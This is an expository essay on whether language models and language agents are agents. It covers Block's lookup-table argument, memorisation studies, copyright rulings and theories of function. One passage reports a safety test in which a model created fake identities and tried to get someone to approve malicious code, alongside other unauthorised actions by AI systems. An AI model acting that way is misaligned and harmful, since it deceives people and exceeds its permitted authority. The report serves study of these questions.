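# When Does a Store of Text Become an Agent? Artifacts, Extended Minds and Language Models

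## Stores of text, language models and agents

A store of text is anything that holds text and provides it without having goals of its own, such as a library, a dictionary or a railway timetable. An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals, as people and many animals do. Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to classify as either. Companies train them on enormous quantities of writing, and a model by itself only produces text. But when connected to some ordinary software, a model can also search the web, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps.

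Researchers disagree about whether language models are agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent and call it a "library-that-talks". Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, count suitably equipped language models as agents.

The dispute matters in practice now that language models carry out long tasks with nobody guiding the steps. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testing organisation METR estimates the longest tasks that AI systems finish half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR has warned there since May 2026 that its current tests cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

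### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a stretch of text, and the output is a list of probabilities for what might come next. The calculation works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word.

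Barandiaran and Almendros trace, step by step, how text is generated by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that set the pattern for later ones. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their example begins with the words "Elephants don't play". Software cuts these words into five tokens and replaces each with a number. The network transforms the numbers in 96 successive stages, each of which takes account of how the tokens relate to one another, and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted into probabilities, and a random draw weighted by them, called sampling, picks one of the highest-scoring tokens. If the draw picks "chess", the software adds "chess" to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This repeats until the draw picks a special token that marks the end. Because the draw is random,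 the same opening can also lead to "video games", or to a full stop straight after "play".

The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program takes a passage from a huge collection of writing, runs the model on the beginning of it, and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For GPT-3, the collection came to about 300 billion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text plausibly and unreliable at following instructions. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

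To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of requests paired with good replies. People then rank the model's own replies, and developers adjust its weights to favour the kind that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Developers also train the most advanced models to write out their working before they answer.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason or plan because it only predicts tokens. The inference relies on the first stage of training and overlooks the later training, which rewards things other than prediction. It also mistakes the task a system was trained on for a full account of what the system does. Their point rules out this quick dismissal, but separate evidence is needed to show whether a particular model reasons, plans or has goals.

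The weights do not change while people use the model. Everything that can affect the next token is either in the weights or in the text the model receives, which can be no longer than the model's context window. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words; newer models allow far more. When a chatbot seems to remember how a conversation began, the software has fed the beginning back in along with the latest message. Barandiaran and Almendros liken the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and pictures he makes for himself.

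### From model to language agent

A language model on its own can produce the words "search for the museum's opening hours", but it can't run the search. That requires a harness, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it text, runs its commands and keeps its files. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. When this combination runs in a loop with tools and memory files, it is usually called a language agent.

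Suppose someone asks a language agent to arrange a museum visit for Saturday. The harness combines the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and any notes from earlier work into one text. The model continues this text, perhaps with a line of planning and then a search command in an agreed format. The harness picks out the command, runs the search, appends the results to the text and calls the model again. This time the model may write a command to buy a ticket. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message, and no person has to approve the steps in between. If the work will resume another day, the model can write a note with the museum's address. The harness saves the note in a memory file and puts it back into the context window next time. METR tests models in the same arrangement and calls the harness a "scaffold".

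Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a chat user reads each reply and can ignore a bad one. When an agent runs in a loop without a person checking each step, a mistake becomes part of the text that the next step starts from, and mistakes can pile up. Their example is a cake that ends up in the fridge instead of the oven, although 98 percent of the work was right.

### Artifacts, and two senses of "agent"

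Guidebooks, models and harnesses are all artifacts, or at least candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose. The maker must mean to produce the object, which excludes a woodcarver's shavings, and must alter some material, which excludes a stick that you pick up and throw for a dog. An artifact need not be solid, and some philosophers count software. The boundary of the category is unclear, since a garden path that people wear down by accident can look exactly like one that somebody made by walking it on purpose. A model's weights are also a little unclear as a case, because engineers set up the training deliberately but don't choose any of the numbers.

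The definition leaves open whether an artifact can also be an agent, since a thing that serves its maker's purpose may or may not have purposes of its own.

The word "agent" has an even wider range of meanings. In the broadest sense in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that brings about a change is an agent, so rain is an agent when it changes rock. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to act intentionally. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Some philosophers require less and include bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to stay alive. Harry Frankfurt was interested in a fuller kind of agency, and argued that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them.

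Two of these senses matter most for language models. In the thin sense, an agent selects actions that serve a goal, wherever the goal came from. A chess program that picks moves likely to win is an agent in this sense. In the thick sense, an agent has goals of its own, can give its reasons for acting, and can fairly be blamed when it acts badly.

Engineers mostly work with the thin sense. Van Duijn and colleagues require only that an agent act, observe the effects and adapt what it does next. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a definition from the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in which an agent takes goal-directed actions across several domains with limited outside control. *Active Inference* (2026) traces the split between thin and thick senses to the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings,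 who offered a weak and a strong definition decades ago. Their weak definition covers software that runs independently, communicates with people, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative toward goals. Their strong one adds beliefs, intentions, emotions and an understanding of one's obligations. AI researchers kept the weak definition. *Active Inference* describes it as too simple, but suggests that the strong one may require features too human to build.

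The philosopher Christian List has proposed something in between. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that List's intentional agent has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A cat stalking a bird seems to fit this definition, but we don't hold cats answerable for what they do. The thick sense therefore combines two requirements, having goals of one's own and being answerable, and one can be met without the other.

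*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, cautions that "agency" in philosophy and ethics means something rather different from "agentic AI" in their own field. When a company sells an "agent", it promises software that pursues a task. A customer who infers that the software can also take responsibility for the result has confused the two meanings.

### One sentence in five places

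In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds his way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York by looking up the address in a notebook he always carries. The sentence in his notebook, "The museum is on 53rd Street", could also be stored elsewhere.

| Place | How the sentence got there | How it comes out | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
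| A guidebook | An author wrote it | A reader opens the page | The reader decides whether to go |
| A table of scripted answers | A programmer typed it next to the question "Where is the museum?" | A program matches the question and prints the answer | The person who asked decides whether to go |
| Otto's notebook | Otto wrote it | Otto looks it up, as he does every day | Otto walks to 53rd Street |
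| A model's weights | Training on many people's writing adjusted the numbers | The model computes probabilities and sampling picks the words | The person who asked decides whether to go |
| A language agent's memory file | The model produced it in an earlier session and the harness saved it | The harness loads the file into the context window | The model produces a command to book a taxi to 53rd Street, and the harness runs it |

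One difference between these places is physical. In four of them a person could find the sentence spelled out in letters, but in the weights it exists only as a tendency to give the tokens for "53rd Street" a high probability after certain words. The same weights can also produce the address in French, in a rhyme, or incorrectly.

If the museum moves, someone can correct the line that gives its address in the guidebook, the table, the notebook or the memory file. The model's weights have no such line, but developers can train the model further, or someone can put the new address into the context window, which leaves the weights unchanged.

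Another difference is whether a person reads the text before it is acted on. Readers of the guidebook, and people who put their question to the table or the model, can weigh the answer before they set out. Otto reads his notebook too, but he relies on it so steadily that Clark and Chalmers compare it to another person's memory. The language agent can book the taxi without any person having read the sentence in its memory file, and in that respect the file seems least like a library book. But a printout of the file is as inert as a page of the guidebook, so the difference, if there is one, may belong to the surrounding system and not to the store. A sceptic can deny that there is any difference in kind. Somebody built the agent and somebody asked it for a taxi, so on this view the booking depends on human purposes just as the guidebook does, though less directly.

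### Three questions in one

The question of when a store of text becomes an agent contains several questions, and answering one does not necessarily settle the others.

Fourie, following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, contrasts two views of what makes something an agent: a standard view, on which agency requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and a non-standard view, on which it comes in degrees and begins with the mere capacity to interact. People who agree about how a language agent works could therefore disagree about whether it is an agent, since it could qualify as an agent on the non-standard view but not on the standard one.

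Someone who is sure that the taxi booking involved an agent may still be unable to say which thing was the agent. The booking involved a set of weights, a harness, a memory file and a character, meaning the speaker that the model's text presents, such as a polite assistant with a name. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. If an operator replaces the model overnight but keeps the memory file, it is unclear whether the same agent resumes work in the morning.

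The consequences for blame and trust are a separate question. Fourie describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, created fake identities and tried to get a person to approve malicious code. In other incidents, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, and Fourie finds that nobody has attributed these to any particular agent, whether the company or the individual developers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI agents already promote goals of their own, so governance cannot rely only on holding the people they act for accountable. This argument depends on a view of what makes something an agent. Fourie avoids taking such a view by separating legal from moral agency. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and be sued while philosophers still argue over whether it is a moral agent, and the law might one day treat an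 AI system similarly.

What it means to trust a source also depends on whether the source is an agent. A traveller who looks up an address in a guidebook relies on the care of its author and publisher. A traveller who asks a friend also relies on the friend's wish not to mislead, and has a different complaint if the address is wrong.

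## Could a large enough table of answers be an agent?

A table with one scripted answer, such as the address of a museum, is no more an agent than a guidebook is. A bigger table could answer more questions, and in principle a table could have an answer for everything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with such a table could converse as well as any person and still have no intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason, not cleverness. An agent in the thick sense, with goals and reasons of its own, needs at least thought or reason, so the argument bears on agency too.

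### The lookup machine

The argument starts from a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool, as Block points out. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so as to talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stricter standard, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks whatever. He then argues that even this standard fails:

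1. People can type only so much in an hour, using a limited set of characters, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large enough team could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible throughout.
3. A simple machine could converse from this list. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would have a sensible reply to anything.
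4. A machine that does only this has no intelligence. Block puts it on a level with a toaster.

If all four steps hold, a capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Block calls this doctrine psychologism. It allows for thinkers that work differently from humans. Block imagines Martians whose minds follow quite different engineering principles, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one process, looking up complete replies, is not thinking.

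Block extends the argument from conversation to action. Sense organs can distinguish only a limited number of signals, or could be limited in this way without any loss of intelligence. Programmers could therefore in principle list every possible hour of sights and sounds, with a suitable movement for each moment. A robot that followed this list would walk to the museum when asked and step around a puddle on the way. Anyone who applied the thin definition of an agent to the robot's behaviour alone would have to count the robot as an agent. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing so explains its behaviour well, face similar pressure to accept that the robot has them.

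### How large the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. A keyboard with 50 keys allows 50^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 keystrokes, which is roughly an hour's steady typing. That is about 10^16,990 strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, and Block considers a smaller estimate that leaves them out. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10^1,500 possible conversations. He also describes a smaller machine, whose programmers write one good reply to each remark and arrange the results as a branching tree. Only the questioner's 50 sentences then vary, but that still makes 10^750 branches.

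Block replies that for his argument to work, the machine only has to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. The view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He also suggests shrinking the table by limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or by imitating a bored and inattentive person, who would need fewer good replies. He concedes that these tricks only delay the point at which the table becomes impossibly large.

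This answer works against defining intelligence by behaviour, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence. A universe of 10^80 atoms is too small to hold a complete list of hour-long conversations, so nothing that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up can be relying on one. Good conversation is therefore evidence of some other process, though it does not identify that process.

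The philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding in 1978 to an early version of the paper, wanted to write this point into the definition. He proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this amendment supports his own position, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that the condition is right. If human thinking relies on methods that only postpone the exponential growth, as it may, a strict version of the rule would disqualify people. A lenient version might let in a trimmed-down table.

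Block's other counterexample is a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body. It needs no enormous table, but Block thinks it would only be calculating trajectories, not thinking the person's thoughts. This example is less persuasive than the table because the computer would at least track everything that happens in the person's brain. Block admits that his case here is incomplete.

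### Whose intelligence it is

Block says that any intelligence the lookup machine shows belongs to its programmers. One could object that the same is true of every machine people design. Block answers that it depends on who thought of the machine's particular reply. If the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. If engineers instead gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its puns would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even though their parents did a great deal to produce it. Block compares the lookup machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that none of the brilliance in the games is the player's own.

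The same reasoning applies to wishes. Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. If the machine then types that it would like to go home, the programmers have imagined that wish for a character, and neither they nor the machine needs to want that.

But authorship cannot be the whole explanation. In a footnote, Block imagines an identical machine created by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, and judges it just as unintelligent. He thinks the defect is that its processing is too simple. He says it lacks "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles, and regrets that he can't say much more.

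A table of answers may fall short of being an agent because no single piece of information in it guides many different actions, as beliefs and goals seem to do. A complete table would contain the museum's address separately in every conversation where somebody asks the way. Because no entry affects another, the programmers would have to rewrite them all if the museum moved. A person who hears once that the museum has moved will give different directions, take a different route and perhaps leave earlier.

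Some people will still reject the fourth step and say that a robot that behaves exactly like a person should count as a thinker, whatever is inside it. Block has no proof that they are wrong. He relies on a judgement that most people share once they know how the machine works, and he accepts elsewhere in the paper that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate.

### Is a language model a table?

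Philosophers call the lookup machine "Blockhead", and Millière and Buckner discuss the suspicion that language models are Blockheads in practice. Models train on a large share of everything people have written, so perhaps they find a matching passage and repeat it.

A language model could in principle be written out as a table. GPT-3's vocabulary and context window allow about 10^9,628 full-length inputs, and each leads to one list of probabilities. But GPT-3 contains only its weights, not this table, and software uses the weights to calculate a line of the table when it is needed. If intelligence depends on how an answer is produced, a table and a calculation with the same results can differ in intelligence.

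A more realistic suspicion is that the weights hold the training text in some scrambled form. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much text the weights could hold, using the link between predicting text and compressing it. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, because more likely passages can be given shorter codes. For example, if a model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2^10, a 10-bit code is enough. The number of bits a model saves on a passage therefore indicates how much information the model holds about it.

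Some of the saving may come from general skill. A model that can add will save bits on a correct sum that was never in its training data. To separate skill from memory, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model that stands for general patterns, and count only the extra saving:

memorised bits = code length using the reference model alone − code length using both models

To measure how much a model can memorise, researchers trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The models memorised small collections completely, but as the collections grew, every model reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling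 the computer memory for each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could memorise 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. If its training text came to 60 terabytes, which is roughly 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each, the model could hold about one part in 1,900 of it. Morris and colleagues give a size of about 7 terabytes for a collection of 15 trillion tokens, but even then the model could hold less than half of one percent of it.

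This example applies a result from small models to one at least 3,500 times larger, and the figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for another family of models. A complete copy is impossible despite these differences, because 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fill a 140-gigabyte file, and no compression method could fit 60 terabytes of varied writing into that.

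### Models as compressed text

Most of a language model's training text cannot be recovered from its weights, so the model is unlike an ordinary compressed file, which restores every letter when unpacked. Compression can also turn a list of answers into a method for producing them. A printed list of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers would run to thousands of pages, while the method that children learn at school fits on one. Replacing the list with the method compresses it, but the method also works for four-digit numbers, which were never on the list.

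Morris and colleagues found signs of a similar change when they trained models on real text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less about individual passages and began to predict unfamiliar text better. One theory is that a model without room for each passage must share information among passages, and so picks up patterns they have in common. A shortage of memory seems to push language models away from the approach of the lookup machine, which was meant to use memory in place of intelligence.

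### Memorised books and new sentences

Although 32 gigabytes is a small fraction of 60 terabytes, it would have room for some 60,000 novels of 80,000 words, at about half a megabyte each, if the model held nothing else. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models from 2025. The researchers extracted thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from all four. The longest continuous passages were 9,070 words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from xAI's Grok 3 and 821 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They recovered a much smaller share of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book. Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of it, or 1.3 percent. Much of the models' other output reused characters, themes and events from the books without copying the wording.

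A model can produce a passage it hasn't stored. For example, anyone can get a model to write "cat" a thousand times by asking. Morris and colleagues trained models on text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When trained on enough of this text, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never trained on, so general skill explained every success in that experiment.

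General skill at predicting words can't explain the *Harry Potter* passages, because a model that guessed each word correctly nine times in ten would have about one chance in 10^415 of getting 9,070 in a row. Repetition is a likelier explanation, since quotations and copies of a famous book appear many times in text from the web. Language models are therefore, in part, large stores of text.

Other experiments show models going beyond their training text, most clearly when researchers controlled everything the model trained on. Millière and Buckner describe models trained on text in which the verb always came right next to its subject. The models still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words came between the two. They could not have copied this arrangement from a stored example, because their training text contained none.

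*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines another case in detail, a model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. The game has far too many positions to memorise, but the model tended to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. The model had apparently built a record of the board from the moves alone.

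Millière and Buckner also describe a more careful sceptical view, that models do produce new text, but mostly by filling gaps between similar examples, and fail when a task departs too far from those examples. Small changes in the wording of a problem can make a model's performance drop sharply, which is some evidence for this view. It may be right about many tasks, but it is incompatible with comparing the model to a lookup table, because filling a gap means working out an answer that is not in the table.

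### What courts have decided about weights

In copyright cases, courts have had to consider whether a model literally contains the works it was trained on. Two courts reached different conclusions in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. According to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*, the regional court ruled in GEMA's favour. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to return the words of well-known German songs. The court concluded that ChatGPT's weights contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though the lyrics existed there only as numbers. OpenAI could still appeal.

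In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted that an intangible thing can be an "article" under British copyright law, as TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports, but decided that the model was not an infringing copy. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns learned in training. The weights of the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, while a collection of images used in training took up about 220 terabytes.

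The rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA could show lyrics that the model had produced. Getty argued that making the model had involved copying, and that this was enough. It did not argue that the weights contained any of its pictures, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, so a claimant with a memorised picture might have had a stronger case.

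In a further ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in 2026.

The outcome of the appeal will not settle whether a model is an agent, because people who know a song by heart have also stored its lyrics, and they are agents. Block describes a person with a photographic memory who seems to hold a brilliant conversation by reciting lines from a team of philosophers. Listeners would learn nothing from the recital about the person's talent for philosophy, but the person would still have goals.

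### New text and goals

Producing something new does not require goals either. A pocket calculator correctly answers sums its designers never thought of, but has no goals. Othello-GPT does something more complicated, but the experiment showed only that it kept track of the board and tended to make legal moves. It did not show that the model was trying to win, which would have led it to prefer some legal moves to others.

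Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether language models represent things in the world from the question of whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the former and regard the evidence for the latter as inconclusive. In their view, the most important question is whether a model's output is consistent enough that the pursuit of a goal best explains it. Suppose a language agent is trying to book museum tickets and the booking page fails. If it tries another seller, and then another day, its actions change but still lead towards the same result.

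A lookup robot would also do all this, because its programmers would have listed a response to every broken booking page. Since nobody can build that robot, persistence in a real system is some evidence that one goal is guiding many different actions. Persistence does not show whether the goal belongs to the system or only to the people who built it and asked it for tickets.

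## Can a manufactured thing have purposes of its own?

A language agent that tries one ticket seller after another serves a purpose, but so does the guidebook that gives the museum's address. To decide whether the purpose is the agent's own, it helps to distinguish functions, which are what things are for, from goals, which are what things pursue.

### Functions and goals

The guidebook's function is to help visitors find their way. It does this badly if it lists the wrong address, but it doesn't pursue anything. A thermostat is more active, since it switches on the heating when the room cools below 20 degrees, and people sometimes say that it wants the room to be warm. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds it unappealing to call a thermostat an agent. The heart isn't an agent either, though it can pump blood well or badly. A glacier also affects its surroundings,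 but it has no function to perform badly. Functions and goals both set a standard that a thing can fail to meet, but in Butlin's view only things with goals are agents.

A guide dog has both a function and goals of its own. Its function is to lead a blind person safely through the streets, as its trainers prepared it to do. It also wants food, rest and company. If it drags its owner across the road towards a dropped sandwich, it fails in its function by pursuing its own goal. A thermostat that heats a hot room is only broken, and nobody would explain the fault by saying that it had another goal. Conflicts like the dog's are good evidence of goals, although a dog that never strays has goals too.

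### Where functions come from

On the simplest account, an artifact gets its function from somebody's intentions. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because its designer meant it to open them. But Dennett (1990) points out in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that a designer's intentions don't settle what an artifact is for. People now buy old flat-irons to hold doors open, and computers make excellent word processors whether or not their inventors would have approved. Dennett regards the inventor as just another user, and thinks users decide what a thing is for.

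Nobody designed the heart, so intentions can't explain why it is for pumping blood. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that a thing's function depends on the history of its kind. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors to survive, so pumping is the function. The account also fits corkscrews, which factories keep making because earlier ones opened bottles.

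This account of function needs limits, however. Butlin repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. The leak persists because of what it does, but poisoning people is not its function. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, addresses this problem by listing the processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Butlin builds on Shea's list, which allows for the possibility that training gives a neural network functions no engineer intended.

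### Derived and original intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which beliefs, maps and sentences have and icebergs lack. The term covers much more than intentions. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink marks are about Napoleon only because people who know of him use such marks to communicate, so the marks' intentionality is derived. A reader's belief about Napoleon seems to be about him without anyone having to use or interpret it. Philosophers call this original intentionality.

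John Haugeland gives the example of an encyclopedia loaded into a computer and equipped to answer questions. On the usual view this is a tool, though a naive user might take it for a person, and its makers gave it its one goal, to answer correctly. A chess computer's goal, to beat its opponent, is less about serving a user, and some of its internal states represent positions on the board. On the usual view, that goal and what those states represent also come from people.

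The American philosopher John Searle turned the distinction into an argument that computers cannot think, because any meaning their states have comes from the people who program them. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, ranks it among the most influential arguments for that conclusion. Critics of *The Extended Mind* make a similar complaint about Otto's notebook.

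### The coin machine and the survival robot

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, accepts that meaning in machines is derived, and argues that meaning in people is derived as well.

The argument begins with a drinks machine in the United States that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into an internal state that seems to mean "this is a US quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight can produce the same state, which is then a mistake only because the owners want the machine to detect quarters. Physics alone doesn't make it a mistake, because the slug may cause the state just as reliably as a quarter does.

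Suppose the machine then goes to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, and standard machines cannot tell the two apart. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but if a Panamanian drinks company chose it for its ability to detect balboas, the same internal state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and the machine makes an error when a US quarter produces that state. If the machine reached Panama by accident, Dennett thinks its first response to a balboa means nothing, and its later responses acquire a meaning once somebody puts it to use.

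Few people mind this conclusion about a drinks machine, but many resist a similar one about a person. Dennett imagines moving a man named Jones to a planet with animals called schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Believers in original intentionality think that when Jones looks at a schmorse, there must be a fact about whether he is mistaking it for a horse or correctly thinking of it as a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need not be one, just as there is none for the machine.

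To support the comparison, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live that long only by sleeping in a capsule that needs power and protection for about four hundred years. The capsule could stay in one well-chosen place, but then it couldn't move if conditions there changed. A better plan is to build a large robot to carry it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid danger, and bargain or compete with robots protecting other sleepers. Since the sleeper can't give it orders, it must be able to set and revise smaller goals for itself. It might spend a century on a project the sleeper would have thought foolish, and another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

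By the usual standard, this robot has only derived intentionality, because its builder made it for the builder's own ends. Dennett points out that biology describes organisms in much the same way. The biologist Richard Dawkins called them "survival machines", bodies that natural selection has shaped to carry genes into later generations. If people are related to natural selection as the robot is to its builder, their thoughts are as derived as the robot's. But people plainly have beliefs and goals, and sometimes act in ways that hinder the spread of their genes. Derived intentionality would therefore not prevent something from having beliefs and goals. Dennett and Haugeland apply this conclusion to a shopping list, which has the same status whether the shopper writes it on paper or remembers it.

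Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, is surprised that many philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical, since biologists agree that the process that designed human bodies tracks the "interests" of genes.

### Is natural selection like a builder?

Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor reply that the robot's builder wanted to stay alive and had a plan, whereas natural selection has no desires or plans, and so no intentions from which human thoughts could derive their meaning. Searle goes further and denies that biology contains functions apart from people's interests. In his view, hearts cause blood to move, and people call this their function because they value survival.

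This reply gives good reason to doubt that human meaning is derived from anything, but it is a much weaker argument against original intentionality in machines. If a process with no intentions produced creatures whose thoughts have original intentionality, then a history of blind selection can be enough to produce it, and a machine might have a similar history.

Fodor also objects that any theory basing meaning on selection would leave meaning indeterminate, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises him. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, and those that did so in the past caught more flies. Their history is the same whether the state in a toad's visual system means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", because where toads lived, the small, dark, moving things were usually flies, and so food. Dennett accepts this consequence. He thinks that when two accounts of a thing's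 function fit equally well, no further fact decides between them. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces her differences with Dennett to his view that finding purposes, in nature or in people, is a kind of interpretation and always leaves some freedom.

Nanay finds a different problem with the comparison. A designer's plan is enough to determine what a corkscrew is for. Natural selection acted on the hearts of earlier animals, so it determines what a heart today is for only if that heart is the same kind of thing as theirs. We can't establish this by shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart, or by descent, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are different kinds of limb. Biologists usually classify organs by function, but the history of selection was supposed to explain function. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality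 is derived in a sense in which ours is not, but adds that this does not show that computers can't think.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske based his account on what an individual learns, rather than on its ancestors or builders. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that pecks at red pellets. The bird's visual system already goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. Because pecking then brings food, the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Through this learning, the state acquires the function of indicating red pellets. A thermostat fails Dretske's test because an engineer connected its sensor to the heating.

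Dennett asked why the connection must come from learning, when evolution or design could produce the same one. One possible answer, which Butlin mentions without fully defending, is that a learner depends less on what its designer knew. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This claim is hard to maintain for systems whose engineers set only the method of learning and leave the rest to training.

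### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights much as evolution selects traits. Natural selection preserves traits that help organisms reproduce, and training preserves combinations of weights that reduce the model's prediction error. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes create a standard for what counts as working normally.

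In one respect, training is a better basis than evolution for saying that a thing has purposes of its own. Nanay's problem arises because selection acted on ancestors, while the function is supposed to belong to their descendants. Training adjusts the same set of weights that is later used, so it more closely resembles the way Dretske's bird learns.

Deliberate selection by people does not, on its own, make the resulting purposes derived. People bred dogs for qualities they wanted and trained them with rewards they chose, but a guide dog's wish for its dinner isn't derived from its breeder. A sceptic who says that a network's functions are derived from its engineers therefore needs more evidence than the fact that they chose the training text and the measure of error. The comparison with dogs is imperfect, since dogs' ancestors had wants before anyone bred them, whereas a network begins as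 random numbers.

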